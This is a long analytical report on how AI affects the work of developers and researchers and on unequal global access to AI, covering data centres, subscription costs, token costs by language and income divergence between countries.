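The evidence on jobs gives the strongest support to the view that experienced developers gain and beginners lose. The payroll data show employment falling among young developers but not older ones, and the Copilot study traces a fall in junior hiring to a particular AI tool. That fall was in code-heavy junior jobs, which also fits the idea that AI takes over tasks that are easy to separate from the rest of a job. "Gain" is too strong for experienced developers, however. More of them are employed, but their base pay has not clearly risen faster, and fewer firms are recruiting them from outside.

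Older developers' employment has grown and job adverts have partly recovered, which fits the view that cheaper software means more work for developers. However, the firms that adopted Copilot did not employ more technical staff a year later. Either they did not produce much more software, or they produced it without needing more people. New companies may have hired more, but neither the ADP sample nor the Copilot study includes many of them.

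Flat base pay is what we would expect if developers now produce more and the gains go to the owners of AI. It does not prove that the owners receive the gains, because neither study measures profits. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the share of American income going to the owners of capital is rising, but it was already rising long before AI could have had much effect.

The Copilot study covers a tool that suggested lines of code and answered questions. The study's data end in June 2025, before coding agents spread through large companies. Anthropic introduced the company version of its agent Claude Code in August 2025, and Cursor followed in October. Agents that complete whole tasks could extend the fall in hiring to more experienced developers, who kept their jobs after Copilot arrived partly because it could do so little of their work. The ADP data run for another year, during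 which the gap for the youngest workers kept widening, and the Stanford researchers now see weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

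## Who gains and loses when research is automated

Researchers spend much of their time on the same tasks as developers, such as writing code, cleaning data and checking results, but universities and funders hire them largely for what they have published and seldom buy a particular finding. Researchers train in a series of junior posts, first as research assistants, then as doctoral students, then as postdocs, who hold temporary jobs after the doctorate. AI can hurt junior researchers by doing their work, and also by making publications so common that a long list of them no longer stands out.

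### What AI does in research

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that people still understood almost none of the proofs. The theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. Moshkovitz found the paper with the proof impossible to read without AI, and asked the OpenAI model Astra to piece together claims scattered across the paper.

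Mathematicians are taking up AI quickly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that disclose substantive AI use rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August. AI is also cheap compared with a research assistant, since the afternoon of agent work in the earlier example costs $20 and an assistant costs $25 an hour.

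Laboratory science has changed less. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise work out by slow experiments. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that laboratories still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seem to use the predictions to help with those experiments. Basic research on proteins whose structure nobody knew before AlphaFold grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins, so in this case AI created work for people with laboratories.

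### Fewer hours per study, or bigger studies

Research assistants search the literature, clean data and write code. AI does these tasks well, so it could reduce assistants' hours, but researchers may do more analyses when each one takes less time. Suppose a study has 10 analyses, each taking an assistant 20 hours. If AI cuts each to 8 hours, the study needs 80 hours instead of 200. The assistant keeps all 200 hours only if the professor expands the study to 25 analyses.

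Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, looked for these effects in economics working papers, which are drafts that economists circulate before publication and whose acknowledgements usually name the assistants. Fourie compared papers by the same economist, because some economists always have more money for assistants or thank people more generously. Papers that did not disclose AI use named 0.83 assistants on average. Those that did named 0.55 more and were about five pages longer, mostly in the appendix.

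Papers that used AI for work such as coding, data or analysis named more assistants than usual, but papers that used it only for writing did not. This fits the idea that easier analysis leads to bigger studies, and makes it less likely that economists who disclose AI use are simply more careful about thanking people. However, an economist with an ambitious project may both hire assistants and use AI, in which case AI did not cause the hiring. The result also depends heavily on a few series of papers, and leaving out papers with more than eight assistants shrinks it by about two-fifths.

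Since 2022, the share of papers from universities, central banks and similar institutions that credit a research assistant has stayed between 27% and 32%, while the share disclosing AI use has risen from zero to about one in six. Research assistants may still have lost paid hours. Fourie points out that an assistant who used to spend a year on one paper may now do short tasks on three, so credits can triple without any new jobs.

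Some research assistant jobs may never be created. Fourie cites Jiang and Wang, who found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with and without assistants. An economist who can do the routine work with AI has less reason to apply for a grant to hire someone. Fourie's own paper names no human assistant, but credits Claude Fable with coordinating the revision, Gemini 4 Argon with drafting the text and GPT-6 Astra with helping to prepare the code.

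The work that remains may also demand more of assistants. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the market for pre-doctoral assistants, graduates who work for a professor hoping for a good doctoral place. It predicts that professors in data-heavy fields will want assistants who can manage AI, while professors in theoretical fields will look for conceptual skill. Applicants would need more co-authored papers to stand out, and recommendation letters would praise original ideas more often than good coding. These predictions still need testing, but if they are right, assistants face the same training problem as junior developers.

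### Publications, careers and English

Researchers who use AI to write publish more. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied 107,418 authors in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They identified AI-assisted writers by words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release, and compared them with similar authors whose wording had not changed. The AI-assisted writers published 19% more peer-reviewed articles than the comparison group in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other ways of identifying them give estimates of 52% to 88% for 2025.

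They published more articles, but the average prestige of the journals rose by only about 1%. For an author's best-placed article of the year, journal prestige rose by 5%, which matters because hiring committees look at the best work first.

Early-career researchers and authors from countries whose languages are very different from English gained most. For them, writing in English had been an extra burden. The same groups appear to be adopting AI writing fastest. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), the estimated share of AI-written sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points after ChatGPT's release for authors in those countries and 4.6 points for authors in English-speaking ones.

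AI may not have caused all of the 72% gain, because researchers with several nearly finished projects have more reason to start using it. The gain is also relative to people who write without AI. Once everyone uses AI, everyone has more articles, but universities have no more jobs to offer. Early adopters could therefore gain an advantage that later ones cannot.

An earlier and much larger comparison covers the use of AI for research as well as writing. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.85 times as many citations as those who do not. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), the paper behind those figures, estimates that junior scientists who use AI become established in 7.33 years instead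 of 8.70. Ambitious and well-funded scientists probably adopt new methods sooner, so AI is unlikely to explain the full size of these gaps. Science as a whole gains less than individual scientists do, because AI use shrinks the range of topics they study by 4.63%.

In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disavowed an influential 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the university, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper, which no longer counts as evidence, had reported that AI greatly increased the number of new materials discovered at a large company and that the best scientists gained most.

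### When publication counts stop separating candidates

Hiring committees could once judge candidates partly by the length of their publication lists, because papers were hard to produce. If a strong candidate needs four months to write a paper and a weak one needs twelve, the strong candidate will have three times as many. If AI lets both write one in a month, committees can no longer tell them apart by counting papers.

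Theoretical computer scientists are already changing their rules. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely for 2027. Its list of submissions now has 1,665 papers, even though each author may appear on at most five.

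STOC allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantive use. They can no longer submit anonymously, and the organisers publish every submission. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of the authors explains the work, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee calls these rules experiments.

ICLR, a major AI conference, has set a submission limit that falls hardest on beginners. Submissions tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to the STOC committee. ICLR now lets authors submit up to 20 papers each, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference. A doctoral student who is new to these conferences and has three good papers can therefore submit only one of them.

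*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who ask hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand them, for example through a blackboard talk. The cutoff would protect people who built their record before AI could write papers, but it would also give them an advantage. A candidate who published eight papers before July 2026 could present all eight and three more, while a student who started this autumn could never present more than three.

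Some hiring committees and funders already judge a few papers closely. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions ask applicants for three papers, and that German and Dutch funding agencies also judge a small number. But only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for worked this way. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Cornell University, writes in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that committees should state in this year's job adverts which kinds of work they expect to stay valuable. Otherwise students have to guess what to spend their next few years on.

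Fortnow doubts that the other usual evidence can replace publication counts. Candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees judge them by those disclosures, and many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-written. Talks and long interviews are harder to fake, but they take much more of the committee's time.

### Compute and researchers

In AI research, the balance between people and machines depends partly on how well compute can replace thinking. Researchers need compute to run experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up well for less of the other, and complements if it does not. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) give reasons to see compute and thinking either way. A clever researcher may get the answer from a small experiment instead of a large one, but ideas eventually need testing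 at scale.

If a company minimises its costs, then in Whitfill and Wu's model the amount of compute it uses per researcher is proportional to

(researcher's wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. A σ above 1 means that the two are substitutes, and a σ below 1 that they are complements. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

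The two estimates have opposite implications for researchers' pay. Suppose a company splits its research budget equally between researchers and compute, and the price of compute halves. If σ is 2.58, the company buys six times as much compute per researcher, and researchers' share of the budget falls from half to a quarter. If σ is zero, compute per researcher stays the same and researchers' share rises to two-thirds.

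The data cannot show which estimate is right. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts include staff who do no research.

Even if compute and thinking are complements, human researchers are safe only while thinking is scarce. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and each takes one researcher a month. With 100 researchers, the company runs one fewer experiment if one leaves. If AI then does the work of 900 more researchers, the company still runs only 100 experiments, and it can run all of them without that person. The owners of the compute gain because compute is now the bottleneck.

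Tasks that AI cannot do protect researchers better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency lets a company do more AI work on the same chips, which makes the human tasks more of a bottleneck and so more valuable. Greater capability reduces the number of tasks that only people can do.

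AI companies do not yet seem able to speed up progress indefinitely without more people or compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raises the productivity of AI research by about 9%. That gain would need to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without added staff or compute. They call this calculation rough, and the effect has been growing. For a better estimate, they want AI companies to publish their spending on researchers and on compute, and the share of technical advances that come from AI.

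Staff at these companies also have some protection that professors lack. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up only 40% of the staff's total pay, and the rest typically includes shares. If the gains go to the owners of AI, some of its researchers will therefore benefit as shareholders.

### What universities can afford

Fortnow also asks whether hiring committees are now rewarding "access to the pricier AI models". Most universities in rich countries can afford a single agent but not large teams of them. At $20 per agent per afternoon, 200 agents cost $4,000 for one afternoon and $160,000 for forty. A professor would have to find that money in a grant, while a company might treat it as an ordinary expense. Universities in poorer countries face the same prices with smaller budgets.

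Money limits what academics can study as well as how fast they work. A university group with a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model cannot repeat that training. It can run smaller experiments and extrapolate, but only a company with the compute can check whether the results hold at full size. Academics may also need AI to understand what companies produce, as Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games proof. But once a company publishes a proof, it is free to read, and mathematicians can build on it without owning chips.

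University hiring is becoming more unequal too. According to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), American universities with large endowments and the leading state universities are still hiring computer scientists, while many others have cut back or frozen hiring. AI is only one of several causes, along with visa policy and cuts in research funding. The blog predicts that the strongest theory students will find good jobs and the next group will struggle.

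Even rich universities are directing scarce posts towards AI. Harvard's science departments are seeking at least five professors who will apply AI to their work, during a hiring freeze (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026, *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*). The dean of science told department heads that this was probably their only chance to add staff in the next year. A young ecologist or statistician who does not use AI is unlikely to get one of those jobs.

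## What access to AI costs in rich and poor countries

A professor with a small grant and a programmer in a poor country face the same token prices as a bank in New York. But price is only one of four barriers to using AI. A country may have no AI data centres within its borders. Its firms may lack the money to rent compute elsewhere, and its people may lack the money for tokens or a subscription. An AI company, or the government of the country it operates from, may also deny them access to a model.

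A country can lack one of these and still have the others. A student in Nairobi doesn't need a data centre in Kenya to use a chatbot, and a French bank with plenty of money may be unable to get the model it wants.

### Where the data centres are

Only 32 countries have data centres that specialise in AI, and more than 150 have none. Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Hawkins and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford counted them by searching the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies ran 87 of the AI hubs they found, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, adds in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that India had at least five hubs and Japan at least four, while Africa and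 South America had almost none.

The count dates from 2025, although Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) still used it in June 2026. Brookings also puts Africa and Latin America's combined share of the world's AI compute at 3%, though more than a quarter of the world's people live there. The 3% is plausible, because *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that over 90% of leading firms' existing and planned AI compute is in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region.

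The Oxford method misses data centres that a government or company builds only for itself, and cloud companies have opened new sites since. S&P Global (2026) counted 238 public cloud regions run by six large providers in January 2026. These regions are clusters of data centres where customers can rent machines. Latin America had 17 of them, up from 8 in 2023. But cloud regions serve all kinds of computing, so more regions in Chile or Mexico may not mean more chips for AI.

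Counts of ordinary data centres show a similar gap but are harder to compare. Nairametrics' *Top 15 African countries with the most data centres in 2026* (2026) cites the International Monetary Fund's figure of about 160 in Sub-Saharan Africa and gives this as 5.5% of the world total, which implies about 2,900 worldwide. But *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from the World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC, counts almost 3,000 built since 2000 in emerging and developing economies alone, most of the new ones in Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa's share is therefore probably well below 5.5%.

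High-income countries had 77% of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025, middle-income countries 23%, and low-income countries less than 0.1% (Mahler, Wang and Weber 2026, *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, World Bank). Per person, the United States had 200 times as many servers as middle-income countries and 20,000 times as many as low-income ones. The gap will not close soon, since about 75% of the capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings.

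Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided countries into a "Compute North" and a "Compute South". According to *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), countries in the North have enough compute to develop AI, while those in the South have enough mainly to run it. A "Compute Desert" has no meaningful AI compute.

A developer in a country without AI data centres can still use AI, because compute is easy to trade across borders. A data centre in another country can process the request and return an answer within seconds. But the developer's country has no legal authority over those machines, and building a data centre on its own soil may not provide that authority either. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee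 control if foreign companies run the facilities.

### Renting compute

Most developers never need to rent AI chips, because the price of a token already covers the cost of the chips. Renting matters to those who want to train a model, adapt one to a local language, or run an open-weight model on machines they control. A hospital might do the last of these if it is not allowed to send patient records to a foreign AI company.

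Rented chips cost money whether or not anyone is using them. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour, a hypothetical but plausible price, and a large open-weight model needs eight of them. Running the model around the clock costs about $17,500 a month. That is $17.50 per developer for a firm with 1,000 busy developers, though a firm that size would probably need more chips. For a firm with ten developers, it is $1,750 each, so small firms do better buying tokens from a company that spreads the cost over many customers. Poorer countries have fewer firms large enough to spread the cost over their own developers.

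The price of renting AI chips has been rising recently, so waiting for it to fall has not helped. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) describes governments as choosing between building compute at home and securing affordable access to clouds abroad. For a low-income country, using clouds abroad is much cheaper to start, but it means paying foreign suppliers every month.

### What a subscription costs compared with income

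The Broadband Commission, a United Nations body, considers basic broadband affordable if it costs no more than 2% of income per person. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies the same threshold to AI. A $20 monthly plan costs $240 a year, so it is affordable only where income per person is at least $12,000 ($240 ÷ 0.02). A $200 monthly plan costs $2,400 a year and would require an income of $120,000. According to the essay, no country has an average income that high.

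The table shows how much of a person's income the plans take. Anthropic's Max plan costs $100.

| Yearly income | $20 plan | $100 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| $6,000 | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| $12,000 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| $60,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| $120,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

The $200-a-month plan costs $2,400 a year, which according to the essay is more than the average income in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti. Even the $20 plan would take more than a tenth of average income there.

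A limit of 2% of income per person can make AI subscriptions look less affordable for developers than they are. Income per person is an average over everyone, including children and farmers, and a developer usually earns far more. A 2% limit also makes sense for a basic service that everybody should have, but a freelancer might sensibly spend 10% of income on a tool that doubles the number of jobs finished. However, the limit can also make access look more affordable than it is, because it leaves out the cost of the computer, electricity and internet connection needed to use a subscription.

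Mahler and colleagues report that a mobile package with 5 gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of the average person's budget in low-income countries, over seven times the affordability limit. Households there spend about 60% of their budgets on food, and the package would take nearly half of what is left. AI would be unaffordable for such a household even if the AI plan were free.

The problem also exists within rich countries. In the essay's analysis of American spending data, only the top 20% of earners can afford the $200 plan by the 2% rule, and the bottom 10% cannot afford even the $20 plan. Still, while $20 a month is hard to afford for most poor Americans, a year at that price costs the average Ugandan more than a month's pay.

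Payment terms, as well as income, can keep people from subscribing. Jonathan Donner of the consultancy Caribou Digital has studied how people in poorer countries pay for mobile phones. His *Is Compute the New Airtime?* points out that AI companies mostly sell through monthly subscriptions and credit cards, which suit prosperous customers. Prepaid phone users buy small amounts of data when they have cash and "dip and sip" to make it last. Donner asks whether AI companies will ever sell tokens in such small amounts.

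### The same tokens save less where wages are lower

An employer saves money by using AI only if the tokens cost less than the work they replace. Suppose an agent does a job for $5 that would take a developer two hours. The firm saves $115 where developers cost $60 an hour, $15 where they cost $10, and nothing where they cost $2.50. The token bill is the same in all three places, so firms save less where wages are lower.

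The gotree run is an unusually favourable case for AI, but even there low wages can remove its cost advantage. The agent cost $251 and replaced between 80 and 680 hours of human work. Those hours would cost at least $4,800 at $60 an hour, but only $240 to $2,040 at $3 an hour, so the human is slightly cheaper at the low end of the range.

Jasani estimated that serious work with agents cost $4,000 per developer per month. A firm that pays its developers $12,000 a month has to raise their output by a third to justify that cost. A firm that pays $500 a month could hire eight more developers with the same money, so the agents would have to add more output than those eight would.

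Low use of AI in a low-wage country can have two causes. Developers there may be unable to pay for it, or their employers may have worked out that people are cheaper. Adoption statistics do not separate the two. Cheap labor becomes a less important cause each time token prices fall, because AI then saves money at lower wages.

### Models that money cannot buy

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected companies. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that governments allied with the United States found only American corporations on the list of partners. OpenAI then also limited the release of its comparable model, GPT-5.5-cyber. Access to these models depended on being selected, and a rich country like Germany was left out along with a poorer one like Kenya.

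Leicht, who writes about AI policy for countries outside the United States and China, expects such limits to spread for three reasons. The first is security. A model that helps defenders find flaws would also help attackers, so defenders get it first. Companies also fear distillation, in which a rival trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one, and may respond by checking customers' identities more strictly. The second is compute, because every extra customer uses scarce chips, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. The third is politics, because a government that controls who gets a model can use that control in trade disputes.

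Leicht describes a future in which a new model goes first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else gets it a few months later, often inside a chatbot or coding tool with usage limits, and by then the next model is already being released in the same order.

This is a forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. The limited releases happened, but Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 generally and for less than the version before it, which we wouldn't expect if the compute shortage were getting worse. Leicht's security argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on prices, and it applies most to the abilities that make a model useful for attacks. Developers who work on security will therefore notice the limits, while those who build shop websites may never notice them.

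AI companies can also stay out of whole countries. Mahler and colleagues note that OpenAI is less present in China, where other companies dominate. Developers in China have good alternatives from its own strong AI companies, but people in a small country without such companies would not.

### Why some languages use more tokens

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The same text in another language can take many more tokens because of how AI companies build their token lists.

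Computers store text as bytes. In UTF-8, the usual standard, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi character three. Many companies build the token list by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the two neighbouring pieces that appear together most often in a large collection of text. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while words that are rare in the collection stay split into several.

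The English word "water" is five bytes long and will normally be one token because it is so common in English text. The Hindi word पानी has four characters and takes 12 bytes. It could be split into up to 12 tokens if the text used to build the tokenizer held very little Hindi, or be a single token if it held a lot. The Swahili word *maji* uses Latin letters and takes only four bytes, but it may still be split into more than one token because Swahili text is scarcer than English.

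English is heavily represented in such collections. Mahler and colleagues report that it accounts for nearly half of web addresses, and that languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have far less text online. A company can reduce the penalty by including more text in those languages when it builds the list, so the ratio differs between models and can change between versions.

If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, an exchange that costs 5.6 cents in English at Fable 5.2's prices (a 2,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer) costs about 17 cents in that language. A subscriber pays nothing extra but reaches the plan's limit after a third as much conversation. Incomes are often lower where such languages are spoken, so the people who pay more tend to be those who can least afford it.

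The penalty is much smaller for developers, because programming languages use English keywords in every country. If 95% of an agent's tokens are code and 5% are in the developer's own language, tripling the tokens in that 5% raises the bill by 10%. Developers who read English can avoid even that by writing their instructions in English, which a shopkeeper or nurse often cannot do.

The quality of AI answers also depends on the language, though the gap between languages has narrowed. Microsoft reports that on a general knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. On a harder version of the test, the newer GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Japan's share of AI users grew by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft gives better Japanese as one reason. But Japanese is the language of a rich country and has a large amount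 of text online. Microsoft also reports a rising average score across 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but that average can rise while the weakest languages lag.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code, in the second quarter of 2026. This is the newest worldwide estimate, as summarised by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The table compares richer industrial countries (the "Global North") with developing countries (the "Global South").

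| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and the gap in percentage points has grown, because the rates in both groups have risen by about a quarter since the first half of 2025 and the South started lower. The ratio between the two rates has hardly changed.

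Much of the difference comes from internet access, which Microsoft puts at 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter figures by these shares suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its new users adopted AI at the same rate as its current ones, the gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to about 6. This probably overstates how much the gap would shrink, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer.

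Income alone does not determine how many people use AI, and usage rates differ greatly among rich countries too. Singapore's rate reached 64.3% in the second quarter, while the United States, where the leading AI companies are, was at 31.3% in the first quarter. Thailand was at 13.4% in the second quarter.

Microsoft bases its figures on anonymous usage data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The adjustment matters most where few people own a Windows computer, as in most poor countries. The measure counts a person who asked one question in three months the same as a developer who runs agents all day.

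Website traffic gives some idea of how much people use AI as well as how many do. In May 2025, according to Mahler and colleagues, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT 3 times as often as those in upper-middle-income countries, 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries and nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. These ratios are much larger than Microsoft's, partly because they count visits rather than users and partly because Microsoft's "South" combines the poorest countries with middle-income ones such as Thailand and Brazil. The data cover only ChatGPT and are a year and a half old.

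Anthropic publishes data on the use of its model, Claude. Mahler and colleagues report that usage scores in poorer countries are about a tenth of those in high-income countries. Claude is popular with programmers and has fewer users than ChatGPT, so these data are a better guide to technical work than to AI use in general.

According to an article from the Center for Global Development, an American research organisation, OpenAI's data appeared to show the gap in ChatGPT use between rich and poor countries shrinking in 2024 and 2025, while Microsoft's later data showed the gap in AI use growing. One explanation is that ChatGPT spread early in rich countries and then gained users elsewhere, while people in rich countries moved on to other AI products that only Microsoft's estimate covers.

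Country averages also don't show who the users are. According to the same article, people in countries with low adoption are more likely than others to use Claude for programming. This is probably because the first users in a poor country are its wealthier people, who often speak English and do office work. Mahler and colleagues found a similar pattern in middle-income countries, where information technology workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of AI use. A developer in Lagos or Hanoi may therefore be much closer to a developer in Berlin in AI use than the national figures suggest.

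### What free and cheap AI can and cannot do

Most people never pay an AI company directly. Donner lists six ways to get AI, and users openly pay its maker in only two of them, by buying tokens or by buying a subscription once the free allowance runs out. The other four are using an employer's or university's licence, using another company's app, using AI inside services such as WhatsApp and Google Search, and running an open-weight model themselves.

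These routes reach some poor people. The Center for Global Development article describes teachers in Sierra Leone who used a specially built chatbot more often than web search, mostly to look up facts but also to plan lessons and handle insurance reports. The teachers didn't need subscriptions because someone else paid for the tokens.

Free plans are much less useful to developers, because an afternoon of agent work costs as much as a month of the $20 plan, and no company can give that away for long. Free users may also get a weaker model when demand is high, and Donner doubts they will always know. Donner uses AI for everything from editing to choosing films, and expects to use it much less without a subscription. A programmer learning to work with agents needs to let them run, fail and try again, which is hard while rationing use.

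A national plan at $5 a month would take 2% of a $3,000 annual income, the same share that a $20 plan takes of $12,000. The AI company must cover its compute costs out of the $5, so such a plan comes with tighter usage limits or a smaller model. Four friends who share a $20 account also pay $5 each, and each gets a quarter of the use. AI companies' terms generally forbid this, and the friends cannot keep their work private from one another.

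Once a developer has downloaded an open-weight model, no company or government can withdraw it, as they could a cheaper plan. The maker can still decide not to release the next version. The World Bank's report argues that open-weight models let developing countries adapt AI to their own needs without building a model from scratch. Donner adds that the low prices of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's appeal to businesses in emerging markets.

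The model files are free, but running them takes hardware that costs money. A laptop can run a small model, but using the largest ones requires renting the chips described earlier or buying access by the token. Small models can still be valuable. Brookings points to InkubaLM, a compact South African model for languages including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, and the World Bank promotes "small AI" such as phone apps that recognise a crop disease from a photograph, mostly without a connection. Such an app helps a farmer a lot, but it cannot do large programming tasks such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

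How much a developer loses by using an older or weaker model depends on the competition. Last year's model may be good enough to build a booking page for a local client, but on an international freelance site, rivals have the best one. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many freelance projects acceptably as Fable 5.1, so a freelancer one version behind may be able to deliver fewer than half as many jobs.

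## Whether unequal access widens income gaps between countries

A freelancer using last year's AI model can lose work to a rival using this year's. Whether countries with less access to AI fall behind in a similar way also depends on what work their people do and how much AI can add to it. Some economists expect AI to widen the income gap between rich and poor countries. Others expect it to help poor countries catch up. Still others expect it to have little effect on the poorest countries, because most people there work on small farms or in informal trade.

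The income gap in this debate is the ratio between two countries' average incomes. If people in one country earn on average 20 times as much as people in another, the gap widens when the richer country's average income grows by a larger percentage, even if both countries get richer.

### How rich countries could pull further ahead

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the steam engine. In 1800, most countries were poor and there was almost no income gap between regions. By 1900, the industrial countries were far richer and their people lived much longer. Slower growth in the other countries was enough to open this gap, even if they did not become poorer.

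Rich countries have the computers, connections and trained staff to adopt AI first, and the gains from an early start compound. If AI adds 2% a year to one country's income for ten years before another country begins, the first ends up 22% ahead and stays ahead even if both then grow at the same rate. In a model of Poland in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the economy never recovers the gains it loses by adopting AI late.

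Rich countries also own most of the companies that sell AI, so part of what poorer countries save by using it goes to rich countries as usage fees. Skilled engineers attract firms and investors, who attract more engineers. UNDP notes that China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, and that six economies account for the more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms in Asia and the Pacific.

Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide* that AI removes the route poor countries once took to become rich. South Korea and China began with farming and raw materials, then moved into light manufacturing, and then into advanced industry and services. If robots make cheap labour unimportant, a clothing company can keep its factory near its customers. AI may also take over routine office services before most poor countries start to export them.

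Trade figures for goods do not yet show unequal access widening income gaps between countries. The World Bank reports that low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of products that AI depends on, such as chips and electronics. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand are the largest exporters in this group. But low-income countries supply almost none of these products, so the AI boom has mainly helped countries that already had factories.

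### How cheap expertise could help poor countries catch up

A chatbot's opinion adds little for a patient in a rich country, who can usually see a doctor, but it may be the only opinion available in a district without one. AI is therefore worth most where experts are scarcest, provided it is right often enough. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers takes generations, and the World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

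The World Bank also estimates that AI puts a much smaller share of jobs at risk in poorer countries than in rich ones, and could improve almost as large a share. According to its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and puts 4.5% at risk of automation. In high-income countries, the shares are 18.7% and 14.2%.

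Latecomers can also skip stages that took earlier adopters time and money. High-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The lag was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release. In a 2026 World Bank survey, 21% of Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand already used AI, mostly through chatbots on mobile phones.

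The computing power needed for a given level of ability has also fallen sharply. In 2022, a model needed 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to match the first ChatGPT. By 2024, a model needed only 3.8 billion, few enough to run on a phone or laptop.

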